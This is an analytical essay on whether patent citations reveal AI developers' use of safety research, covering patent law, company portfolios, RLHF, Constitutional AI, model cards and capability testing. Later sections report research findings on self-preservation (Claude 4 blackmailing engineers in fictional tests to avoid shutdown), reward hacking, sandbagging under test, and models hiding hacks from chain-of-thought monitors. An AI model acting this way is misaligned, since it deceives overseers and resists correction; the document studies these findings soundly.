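A low propensity to patent reduces the chance, called *s* in the first section, that a patent cites a paper in use. Suppose a company patents 30% of the methods it develops from safety papers, and half of those patents cite the paper. Then *s* is 15%, even before any matching errors. If another company uses safety papers just as much and cites them at the same rate in its patents, but patents only 1% of the resulting methods, its *s* is 0.5%. A citation count would make the first company look 30 times as interested in safety research.

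### The legal test for AI inventions

US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematical formulas and ways of doing business. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as a go-between to make sure both sides of a financial trade could pay. Under the court's two-step test, a judge first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge asks whether the claim adds something inventive, and running the idea on an ordinary computer doesn't count.

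The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025). It ruled against Recentive, which had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programs television stations should show. According to *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas* (Crouch, 2025), the judges limited their decision to patents that claim only "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments" and disclose no improvement to the models.

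Five months later, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, the US patent office ruled in favor of an application that did describe such an improvement. Lyon's *USPTO Reaffirms Patent Eligibility for AI Innovations* identifies the applicant as Google's DeepMind. Its researchers wanted to solve "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model gets worse at earlier tasks when it learns a new one. Their method adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to improve performance on the new task while protecting it on the old one.

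Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, explains the reasoning to the office's examiners. The review panel agreed that DeepMind's claims contained an abstract idea, mathematics, but found that the claims as a whole put the mathematics to practical use by improving how the model itself works. The application described benefits such as lower storage needs and a simpler system, and the claims included the step that produced the improvement.

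The ruling did not give DeepMind a patent. The claims still stood rejected as obvious, according to USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025). The case also shows how long a company may seek a patent on a method it has already published. Guillaume Desjardins, after whom the case is named, was one of the researchers who described a method for this problem in the well-known paper *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), and DeepMind was still arguing over the application in 2025.

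Kim's memo guides examiners but does not bind the courts, which remain willing to reject patents on calculations. *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Federal Circuit reversed a lower court that had accepted patent claims on calculating profitability. In November, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions, according to *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026).

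An AI company may therefore get a patent from the patent office and later lose it in court. The office's view matters more for a citation count, because a patent that a court strikes down still has its list of references. If *Desjardins* leads examiners to grant more patents on training methods, citations to safety papers could rise even if companies use no more safety research than before.

The European Patent Convention addresses a similar concern in different words. It excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", and an invention needs a "technical character" to qualify. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, a neural network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor, for example, meets this requirement, but classifying documents solely by their textual content is not in itself a technical purpose. This could make it harder to patent safety research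 on chatbots, much of which is about distinguishing acceptable text from unacceptable text.

### A training method, an output filter and a release policy

Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to refuse questions about making nerve gas without making it worse at helping students with chemistry homework. This is close to the problem in *Desjardins*, since the model has to learn one thing without losing another. The developer would have a reasonable case for a US patent if its application explained how the training achieves this and its claims included those steps. Asserting that the new model is safer would not be enough, because under Kim's memo, examiners should not credit an improvement that is stated without enough detail for a specialist to recognize it.

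The case would be weaker if the developer had used a standard training method on new, well-written refusals. That looks more like the generic machine learning in *Recentive*, although the refusals might improve safety more than a new algorithm would. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has elements of both. Its written principles are content, but having a model criticize and revise its own answers, then training it on the results, is a specific procedure that a developer could try to patent.

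An output filter checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it and blocks anything dangerous. Precedents from older software are encouraging for anyone seeking to patent one. Kim's memo lists patents on virus scanning and detecting suspicious network activity among those the Federal Circuit accepted. It also cites a case in which the court accepted a particular technical arrangement for filtering internet content.

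But patent claims on an email filter failed in another case because they left out the features that supposedly made the filter better. The owner of a chatbot filter would likewise have to claim a particular way of filtering, not just the goal of blocking harmful answers. A better claim might cover a small, fast model that checks every answer and sends only doubtful ones to a larger model. In Europe, even this claim might fail if the examiner saw it as sorting text by meaning. A filter that catches malicious computer code would probably do better there.

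A release policy is the least likely to be patentable. Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons in tests, unless two outside experts approve its safeguards. This may be the company's most important safety measure, but it is a rule for people to follow. US examiners would treat it as an abstract idea, even if the company kept the test scores on a computer. European patent law excludes schemes for doing business as such. The company could perhaps patent a new machine for running the tests, but not the decision to act on the results.

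Eligibility law may therefore partly explain why Septiandri and colleagues found fewer citations to accountability papers than to privacy papers. Such a gap could appear even if companies used both kinds of paper equally.

### OpenAI's patents

IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reported that OpenAI had spent the previous two years filing patent applications on the main uses of ChatGPT. The company had once seemed to rely on secrecy and publication alone.

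The patent analysis company PatentVest counted 69 patent families in OpenAI's name in July 2026 (*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?*, 2026). A patent family is a group of filings on the same invention. OpenAI had filed 49 of the 69 families itself, all in mid-2022 or later. It acquired another 16 with Rain, a chip start-up, and four with Rockset, a database start-up.

These figures include both granted patents and applications. Judging by the codes at the end of the document numbers, 26 of the 49 are granted US patents. The others are published applications, several of which are international versions of US filings on the same list. PatentVest estimates that the portfolio covers only about 34 to 36 distinct inventions.

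PatentVest's list of OpenAI's 49 patent filings suggests that some cover ways of training a model or making it behave well, although PatentVest says that none of the patents does. Six of the filings are in a category called "training/scaling/safety". Another covers training a model to operate a computer by watching videos. A small model learns from labeled recordings which clicks and keystrokes produced each change on the screen. It then labels a large number of ordinary internet videos, and a second model learns from those.

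OpenAI filed that application in April 2023. The method closely resembles one its researchers published in June 2022 for teaching a model to play the video game Minecraft. OpenAI filed within the year that US law allows after publication, so it could still seek a patent.

At least one OpenAI patent application for a product also describes a safety measure. The product is software that lets an AI model control other programs on a user's computer. Before the model acts, a safety layer checks the model's description of what it is about to do and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. This could stop an AI assistant from deleting a customer's files, for example. A study that searched only for patents on "alignment" would probably miss this application.

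Still, PatentVest is right that most of the filings cover visible products, including image generation, document editing and memory. OpenAI filed its patent application on Canvas, a tool for editing documents with ChatGPT, three days before releasing it. It filed four applications on video generation the day before it announced its Sora model. Filing just before a launch protects the company's rights in countries where a public announcement would rule out a patent. OpenAI doesn't launch safety methods that it uses only during training, so it has no such deadline for filing patents on them.

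The two large studies of responsible AI citations could not have captured much of this, because their data ended in 2022, when almost none of OpenAI's own patent filings were public.

### Anthropic's patents

Counts of Anthropic's patents vary widely. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Report* (2025) lists 61 patents in 18 families as of September 23, 2025, including 40 active grants and 12 active applications. GreyB's *Anthropic Patents* (2026) lists 39 patents, 30 of them granted. PatentVest found about 17 families. Since the family counts are close, the patent totals probably differ because Lumenci and GreyB count foreign versions and inactive patents differently.

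The origin of Anthropic's patents matters more than their number. According to PatentVest, Anthropic filed only about one of the 17 families, which covers an AI agent that uses a computer, and acquired nearly all the rest. Patent office records list IBM on the oldest, which date from years before Anthropic existed. Lumenci describes the portfolio as mainly networking, software and computer systems, which is consistent with this account.

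A study that counted citations in every patent Anthropic owns would therefore mostly measure which research other companies cited. If one of the old IBM patents cited a paper on network security, the paper would appear to have influenced Anthropic, even though IBM's inventors or lawyers had chosen it. Researchers can avoid this mistake by attributing each patent's citations to the original applicant, who is named on the patent, rather than to the current owner.

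Anthropic's single patent filing doesn't reflect how much safety research it uses. The company developed Constitutional AI and published it, and a count of patents, or of the papers they cite, would include none of that work.

PatentVest's July 2026 figures exclude most of the patent applications OpenAI and Anthropic had filed since early 2025, so later figures for both companies could differ. If either has begun to patent its safety methods since then, the first evidence may only now be appearing.

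### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Chinese developers

The older frontier developers file many patents. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counted patent families on generative AI published from 2014 to 2023. The table shows WIPO's figures, rounded to the nearest ten, alongside PatentVest's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Patent families | What the count covers |
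|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2,070 | Generative AI, 2014–2023 |
| Baidu | 1,230 | Generative AI, 2014–2023 |
| IBM | 600 | Generative AI, 2014–2023 |
| Alibaba | 570 | Generative AI, 2014–2023 |
| Alphabet (Google and DeepMind) | 440 | Generative AI, 2014–2023 |
| ByteDance | 420 | Generative AI, 2014–2023 |
| Microsoft | 380 | Generative AI, 2014–2023 |
| OpenAI | 49 | All subjects, own filings, to July 2026 |
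| Anthropic | About 1 | All subjects, own filings, to July 2026 |

The comparison favors OpenAI and Anthropic because their counts include every subject and more recent years. Even so, Microsoft has nearly eight times as many patent families as OpenAI.

Meta was not among the ten largest patent owners in WIPO's count, but it has thousands of patents on other subjects, such as headsets. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were all founded in 2023, too recently for the existing studies to include them.

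The same pattern holds for AI patents in general. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) covers AI patents granted worldwide from 2010 to 2023. Multinational companies made up 23% of the firms that held any, but owned 56% of the patents. On average, each multinational held about 20 patents, and each firm operating in one country held about five. These averages exclude companies with no AI patents.

Organizations in China hold 220,463 of the patents, slightly more than half, and those in the United States hold 80,371. Chinese companies file many of their patents only in China, so Tencent may have built on a safety paper in dozens of patents without adding to Ahmed's count.

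In *Owning the Intelligence*, universities and other educational organizations make up fewer than 3% of the patent holders but own more than 18% of the patents. The share in US data may be quite different, but if it is at all similar, university patents could account for a noticeable part of the citations that Ahmed and colleagues attribute to industry.

### OpenAI's promise to use patents only defensively

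In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, for example to bring claims against a company that has sued it over a patent. The pledge dates from October 11, 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). Attorneys told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from firms that make money by enforcing patents.

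OpenAI's patent promise has broad exceptions. It does not protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a legal claim, helps someone else to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". A rival that won over OpenAI's customers with a similar product could arguably be harming the company. The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) concludes that these exceptions make the promise weaker than it looks.

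It is unclear whether a court would enforce OpenAI's patent pledge. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, doubts that the pledge has legal force, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*. He adds that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, an academic article, compares it with a pledge by the vaccine maker Moderna that led to the first court judgment on how to interpret such pledges.

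The legal details of defensive patents and promises not to sue make little difference to citation counts. A company has to file a patent before it can promise not to sue over it, and a defensive patent carries the same duty of disclosure as any other.

### How portfolio size affects a citation count

Suppose three developers use the same safety paper equally. The first has 1,000 patents, the second has 26 and the third has one. If each patent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of citing the paper, independently of the others, the chance that a developer with *n* patents cites it at least once is

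1 − 0.999*ⁿ*.

This gives 63% for the first developer, 2.6% for the second and 0.1% for the third. The differences come entirely from the number of patents.

In practice, the chances are not independent, because a company that cites a paper once is likely to cite it again. This would reduce but not remove the largest developer's advantage in a count like Ahmed's, which includes each paper only once. Counting the citing patents instead would favor the largest developer even more, because it has 1,000 chances to add to the total, while the other two have 26 and one.

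The bias also makes the count slow to reflect changes at the smaller companies. If OpenAI doubled its use of safety research or abandoned it, the total would barely change, while a new policy on disclosure statements at IBM could have a larger effect.

This matters less for questions about industry as a whole. Google and Microsoft supply AI to very large numbers of people, and Google also trains some of the most advanced models, so their patents are relevant. A count of patent citations would be most misleading as a way to compare Google with Anthropic, or to judge whether the companies at the frontier take safety research seriously.

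Reporting the share of each company's patents that cite safety research would be an improvement, since it would stop large portfolios from dominating the total. This would work reasonably well for IBM, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI has only 26 patents, so a single one would shift its share by almost four percentage points. Anthropic has one patent, so its share could only be 0% or 100%.

### What developers no longer publish

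Developers don't publish everything they leave unpatented, so researchers can't simply look at their papers instead. Some developers have become more secretive about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had started to wait six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic.

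DeepSeek, by contrast, described how it trained its R1 model in a paper in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September.

The evidence of growing secrecy is also mostly about research that makes models more capable, and companies may be less secretive about safety research. OpenAI's GPT-4 report came with a long account of the risks testers had found and what the company had done about them. Companies have more to gain from publishing safety work because it reassures customers and governments and helps rivals less in building a better product.

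Anthropic has a further reason to share safety research. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". That purpose lets managers justify giving away a safety method that a rival could use. But it doesn't require them to publish any particular result, and shareholders may prefer them to keep valuable ones secret.

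Secrecy affects patent counts even when the secret research is not about safety. Suppose an academic paper shows how to detect when a model is about to lie. Engineers at a developer turn it into a faster method and use it on every new model, but they neither publish nor patent their work. No patent cites the academic paper, and there is no paper from the engineers to link it to a later patent. If they had published, another company might have patented something based on their paper, and a study of indirect citations could have traced that patent back to the academic paper.

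A patent application can sometimes reveal more than a company's papers do, because the law requires applicants to describe how the invention works. OpenAI's application on controlling a computer describes where the safety check occurs in the sequence of actions and what information it uses. Readers could learn a good deal from such descriptions about which safety techniques companies are developing, even when the applications cite no safety papers.

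## Safety techniques in use that patents do not record

Training from human feedback is probably the most widely used technique to come out of AI safety research, and the two large patent studies would have recorded little or none of that use. They would also have recorded little or no use of Constitutional AI and tests of dangerous abilities. Related patents exist for some of these techniques, but they provide little information about how the best-known developers work.

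The use of a safety technique can go unrecorded in patents for four reasons. A developer may publish a patentable method or keep it secret instead of patenting it. It may adopt a policy or procedure that is hard to patent, such as giving vetted users a new model before everyone else. It may decide not to do something because of a research finding, which leaves no invention to protect. Or it may hire people who already know how to do the work and don't need to look up a paper. Several of these reasons can apply to a single technique. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, for example, takes secret questions, a procedure for acting on the results and experienced testers.

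### Training from human feedback

People can often recognize good behavior even when it is hard to write a formula for it. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain used this ability to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person compared two short clips of a program's behavior and picked the better one. The team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and the program learned by trial and error to earn high scores from it. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

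The reward model gives each clip a score, *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

OpenAI then moved the method from games to text. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and a language model that learned to write summaries the reward model scored highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended this in 2022 to instructions of all kinds. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. Then they used trial and error to maximize

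*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)],

where *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to request *x*, *π* is the probability that the model gives that answer, and *π*₀ is the probability before this stage began. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started, because otherwise it might find strange answers that fool the reward model. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large.

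OpenAI wrote that it used "an existing technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback" to make its models safer and more helpful. A patent citation would not give the technique, the purpose or the product. Google is less explicit, but its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among its training material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback on ordinary chats made up the vast majority of the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless.

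*RLHF for AI Agents* (2025), a survey by the patent search company PatSnap, lists at least eight patent filings on RLHF by the Royal Bank of Canada, three by Google and two each by DeepMind, Sony and four other organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among these eight leading filers, but either could still have a relevant filing because the survey covers only the records that PatSnap's searches retrieved.

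The bank's place at the top of the list is also doubtful. PatSnap describes the bank's filings as systems that reward automated trading programs by comparing how well trades performed, which need not involve human feedback. DeepMind's two filings, on training interactive agents with a reward model, seem much closer to the 2017 paper.

Even if all these patents cited Christiano's paper, the existing studies would probably not have identified it as responsible AI. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, whose papers mostly lack the DOIs that Ahmed's team needed for matching. Its abstract is about Atari games and robots, so a classifier trained on ethics conferences would probably have labeled it conventional AI. Septiandri and colleagues could have found it only through keywords such as "fairness". A citation that either study did find might well have counted as evidence that companies prefer conventional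 AI to responsible AI.

Training from human feedback made chatbots more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to adopt it. Its success is therefore poor evidence that companies will adopt safety research that costs them money. Patent citations do no better at separating commercial motives from safety motives, and in this case they would also have missed that companies were using the technique.

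### Constitutional AI

Human feedback takes a lot of work, including reading disturbing answers. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper proposed replacing much of that work with written principles. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's shed, and the model explains how to pick the lock. The developer shows the model a principle against helping with crime and has it criticize its answer and write a better one. The developer then trains the model on the better answers. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to pick the better answer in each pair, and the developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of people's choices about harm.

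The method has changed since then. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving from a simple list of principles to a document meant to teach the model how to think. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that this document "plays a crucial role in our training process".

Kutasov's team gives a more detailed account of how Anthropic uses the constitution. The company wanted to fix a problem with Claude 4, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The team's most efficient remedy was to train the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. To produce these conversations, they

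1. divided the constitution into short sections,
2. had a model write a difficult situation for each,
3. had Claude draft the user's message and then improve it,
4. had Claude draft an answer, and
5. gave Claude the relevant section of the constitution and had it rewrite the answer to fit.

The last step, a final rewrite, is similar to the criticism and revision in the 2022 paper, and it mattered most. A model trained on the finished conversations misbehaved in about 1% of the tests, compared with 19% when the team left out the rewrite.

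The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the numbers may not hold for Anthropic's newer models. It is much clearer that Anthropic uses the methods. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has significantly updated its safety training with them, and that documents based on the constitution are now one of three main parts of how it aligns Claude.

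None of the 39 patent titles that GreyB lists for Anthropic mentions a constitution, written principles or a model that revises its own answers. Anthropic may still have sought a patent on Constitutional AI, since titles leave out much of what a patent covers and applications from the past 18 months may not be public yet. Other companies may also have patented similar methods. PatSnap describes a 2026 patent filing by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, in which one language model scores another's answers for made-up facts and the scores serve as rewards in training. This resembles the second stage of Constitutional AI, but with a narrower aim.

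Judging by their titles, ten of the 39 patents on GreyB's list cover other kinds of safety work, such as privacy, bias, hostile inputs or explaining a system's output. They include "Private Transfer Learning" and "Mitigating Statistical Bias In Artificial Intelligence Models". But Anthropic acquired nearly all of its patents from other companies. Someone who judged the company's safety work from this list would credit it with several techniques it may never have used, and would miss Constitutional AI, the one it has described in most detail. A count like Ahmed's would be little better, because it leaves out preprints such as the Constitutional AI paper.

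### Model cards

In 2019, a team made up mostly of Google researchers proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card describes what the model should and should not be used for, how the developer tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. If a program that estimates age from photographs is right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for older women, its model card should give both figures, so that a pharmacy considering the program can see the problem before buying it.

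Many developers now publish model cards or longer documents that grew out of them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), also described in its text as a model card, covers malicious use, loss of control and abilities that could help someone do harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Like the original model cards, these documents tell outsiders about a model's limits, but they also cover dangers that the 2019 paper hardly considered.

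Model cards can be late or lack detail. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' abilities and limitations. Google later published a card that critics considered thin. Fortune added that Meta's card for Llama 4 drew similar criticism, and that OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

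Model cards are a fairer test of the patent studies than human feedback or Constitutional AI. The 2019 paper has a DOI and appeared at the conference now called FAccT, which both studies covered, so they had a good chance of detecting any patent that cited it.

A company could seek a patent on software that automatically fills in a model card or checks whether one is complete, and the patent might well cite the paper that introduced model cards. But a developer can write a card, which is a document for people to read, without inventing anything. Ten patents on card-writing software would show that several firms hoped to sell it. Neither the presence nor the absence of such patents would show whether Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

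### Tests for dangerous abilities

To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, a developer first works out how an attacker might do it and where they would need help. The developer then decides what level of ability would be worrying, builds tasks to measure that ability, and compares the model's results with that level. If the model reaches it, the developer should add safeguards or hold back the release.

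Much of the skill in testing a model lies in getting it to do its best. If a model breaks into a practice network on 10% of its attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Testers may therefore give the model many attempts, better tools and improved instructions before they rely on a low score.

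Several developers say they run such tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company adopted its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon adds tests by independent outsiders. It also has a section on whether the model recognized it was being tested and deliberately did badly, a possibility safety researchers had raised years before. xAI reports tests on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

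Governments use the tests too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, charts how models perform on tasks such as a simplified version of copying themselves to other computers.

A developer might be able to patent software that runs these tests or invents new attacks, but it has good reasons not to patent the tasks themselves. A patent application would normally make the tasks public, and a model that had seen them in training could score well or badly for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Some tasks might also give an attacker ideas. The British institute has even less reason to seek patents, since it has no competing product to protect.

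Tests matter because developers act on the results, usually by setting policy. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, it first gave access to a select group of trusted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The aim is to let people who protect hospitals or banks find weaknesses before attackers get the same help. The program depends on Google's choice of whom to trust. Research on dangerous abilities may have greatly influenced that choice, but a patent database is unlikely to record that influence.

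### Decisions not to do something

Some of the most useful research gives developers a reason to leave something alone. One example concerns the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch signs of cheating. For instance, a model asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might write that it will change the tests instead because that is easier. Safety researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

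*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's account of why it does not penalize the model when its reasoning mentions such a plan. The company had examined a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

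If the model hacked 100 times at the start and the 26% increase reflects a real increase in hacks, silent hacks would have risen about fourfold, from about 11 to about 46, but a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the system that gives out rewards. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, so the penalty is a likely cause of the silence about hacking in the other run. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model, but they support caution, especially since leaving the reasoning alone has little downside.

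OpenAI researchers argued against training pressure on written reasoning in 2025, before Google reached the same view. Jack Rae, a technical lead for Gemini, discussed whether developers should avoid such pressure, "as OpenAI recently argued", in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, according to the description of the episode, *Scaling "Thinking"*. So at least one senior person at Google had heard the argument soon after OpenAI made it, through a podcast among other routes. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's work caused Google's policy, since Google's staff could have reached the same conclusion from their own experiments.

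A decision to leave out a penalty would be hard to record in a patent, whereas a training system that hides the reasoning from the part that assigns rewards could be patented, because building one takes some engineering. Outsiders also cannot tell a developer that left out the penalty because of the research from one that never thought of adding it.

Anthropic's blackmail research led to a similar decision to leave certain training data out of later Claude models. The data consisted of thousands of situations much like the test, with examples of good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on it lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve behavior on separate checks. Using it would have removed a warning sign without fixing most of the problem. Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on such situations. Leaving this data out of later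 models is a use of safety research, and nobody outside Anthropic would know about it if the team had not written it down.

Developers differ in how much they protect their models' written reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, objected that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Google still relies on the written text, though Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says that the company is preparing for a time when it can no longer monitor models this way. If OpenAI patented its new technique, patent records would include the approach that worries safety researchers but not Google's decision to leave the reasoning alone.

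### Skills that move with people

Jan Leike helped write the 2017 paper on human feedback while at DeepMind. He had moved to OpenAI by the time of the 2022 paper on instructions, and in 2026 he co-wrote Anthropic's report on teaching Claude its constitution. Amanda Askell worked on the 2022 paper while at OpenAI and later became a lead author of Claude's constitution. Dario Amodei, who worked on the 2017 paper while at OpenAI, now runs Anthropic.

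When researchers change jobs, they take much practical knowledge with them. A paper may explain how to train a reward model, but an experienced researcher also knows how to word the instructions for the people comparing answers, which early signs suggest that the model has begun to exploit flaws in the reward model, and which failed ideas never appeared in a paper. A new employer can use all of this from the first week without citing anything, and the knowledge may have little to do with any invention the company later patents.

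This route is probably important for AI, since Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs choose industry over a university post. Patent citations probably miss much of it, as they missed private contact with academics in the Carnegie Mellon survey.

Patents name their inventors, so researchers could check which of them have published safety papers. If a university privacy researcher joined Microsoft and was named on a privacy patent two years later, that would be good evidence that she had brought her skills with her, even if the patent cited none of her papers. This method would work well for Microsoft and Google but would find little at Anthropic. Several of the people who developed training from human feedback went to work there, but the company has filed almost no patents of its own.

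It is also hard to know how much credit the research deserves, because Leike might have been just as valuable to Anthropic if he had never published the 2017 paper. Hiring a safety researcher shows that a company wanted those skills, but not that it let the researcher change how it trains its models. The reports by Anthropic's staff are stronger evidence because they describe changes to training.

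### Techniques that suit patents

Other safety techniques are much easier to patent. They tend to be separate pieces of software that process an input in a fixed series of steps and produce a result a customer might pay for.

Watermarking is a good example. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets someone recognize text or images that came from an AI model. In one common design for text, the software uses each word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose its next word from the green half. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows how the software made the division can count the green words. Ordinary text should have about half. If a passage of *T* words has *g* green ones, the test is

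*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

A passage with 130 green words out of 200 has a *z* of 4.2, a score that ordinary text would reach by chance only about once in 90,000 passages. The method has definite steps and a measurable result. The owner of a patent on it might also find the pattern in a rival's output, which would make the patent easier to enforce than one on a secret training method.

Privacy methods are often suitable for patenting for similar reasons. One of the patents that Anthropic acquired is titled "Generative Adversarial Network Employed For Decentralized And Confidential Ai Training". Hospitals might want this kind of software to train a model together without sharing patient records. The buyer knows what it is paying for, and the seller can describe the invention without discussing what counts as ethical.

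IBM's word-swapping check for bias in chatbots is of the same kind, as are content filters and the safety layer in OpenAI's patent application on controlling a computer. That layer filters actions instead of messages.

A patent on one of these techniques is a reasonable sign that a company saw some commercial value in it, but doesn't show that it protects people better than an unpatented technique. A filter is more likely to appear in a patent count than a training method or a decision not to release a model. But a filter may catch a dangerous answer after the model has produced it, whereas good training may prevent the model from producing it, and not releasing the model would prevent even more.

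### How patents change the apparent mix of research

Tahaei and colleagues made the clearest comparison between what responsible AI researchers study and what companies patent. They sorted 164 papers and 28 US patents by theme. Each could have more than one theme, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Theme | Papers (of 164) | Patents (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 94 (57%) | 6 (21%) |
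| Fairness | 71 (43%) | 11 (39%) |
| Explainability | 41 (25%) | 13 (46%) |
| Human flourishing | 23 (14%) | 4 (14%) |
| Privacy | 19 (12%) | 4 (14%) |
| Security | 10 (6%) | 2 (7%) |

Governance, which includes guidelines and tools for auditing AI, was the most common theme among papers but the third most common among patents. Explainability ranked third among papers and first among patents. Governance had 2.3 times as many papers as explainability but fewer than half as many patents. Relative to its number of papers, explainability had about five times as many patents as governance.

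With only 28 patents, some of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for governance is about 10% to 40%, well below its 57% share of the papers. The difference for explainability is less certain but probably real. The table shows no meaningful difference for the other four themes.

The choice of papers exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Tahaei's team took them from four conferences on ethics, society and computer use, and 85 of the 164 papers relied on qualitative methods such as interviews and workshops. Papers from a large machine learning conference would have covered more algorithms and less governance. The team classified the patents from their titles and abstracts, and its search for phrases such as "responsible AI" may have picked up patents on explanations more readily than patents on access controls.

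The researchers consider the gap in governance unsurprising, because conferences publish theory, reviews and debate, while patents are closer to industrial applications. That is probably right, but some industrial applications are not inventions. Google's safety framework, its release of Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders and xAI's system card all apply ideas about governance in this way. The table alone can't show whether companies neglect governance research or use it without patenting the results, but these examples show that at least some of them use it.

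Tahaei's table also sorts patents by their own subjects, not the subjects of the papers they cite. A patent on explaining loan decisions could cite a paper on governance. Still, the table is consistent with Septiandri and colleagues' finding that patents cite privacy papers more often than accountability papers.

A patent count can misstate both the amount and the mix of research in use. If companies use 100 papers on testing and policy and 100 on watermarks and filters, but each paper's chance of being cited in a patent is 1% in the first group and 10% in the second, patents will cite about one paper from the first and ten from the second. The count would include only about 11 of the 200 papers in use, and it would suggest that companies use watermarks and filters ten times as much as testing and policy, when they use them equally.

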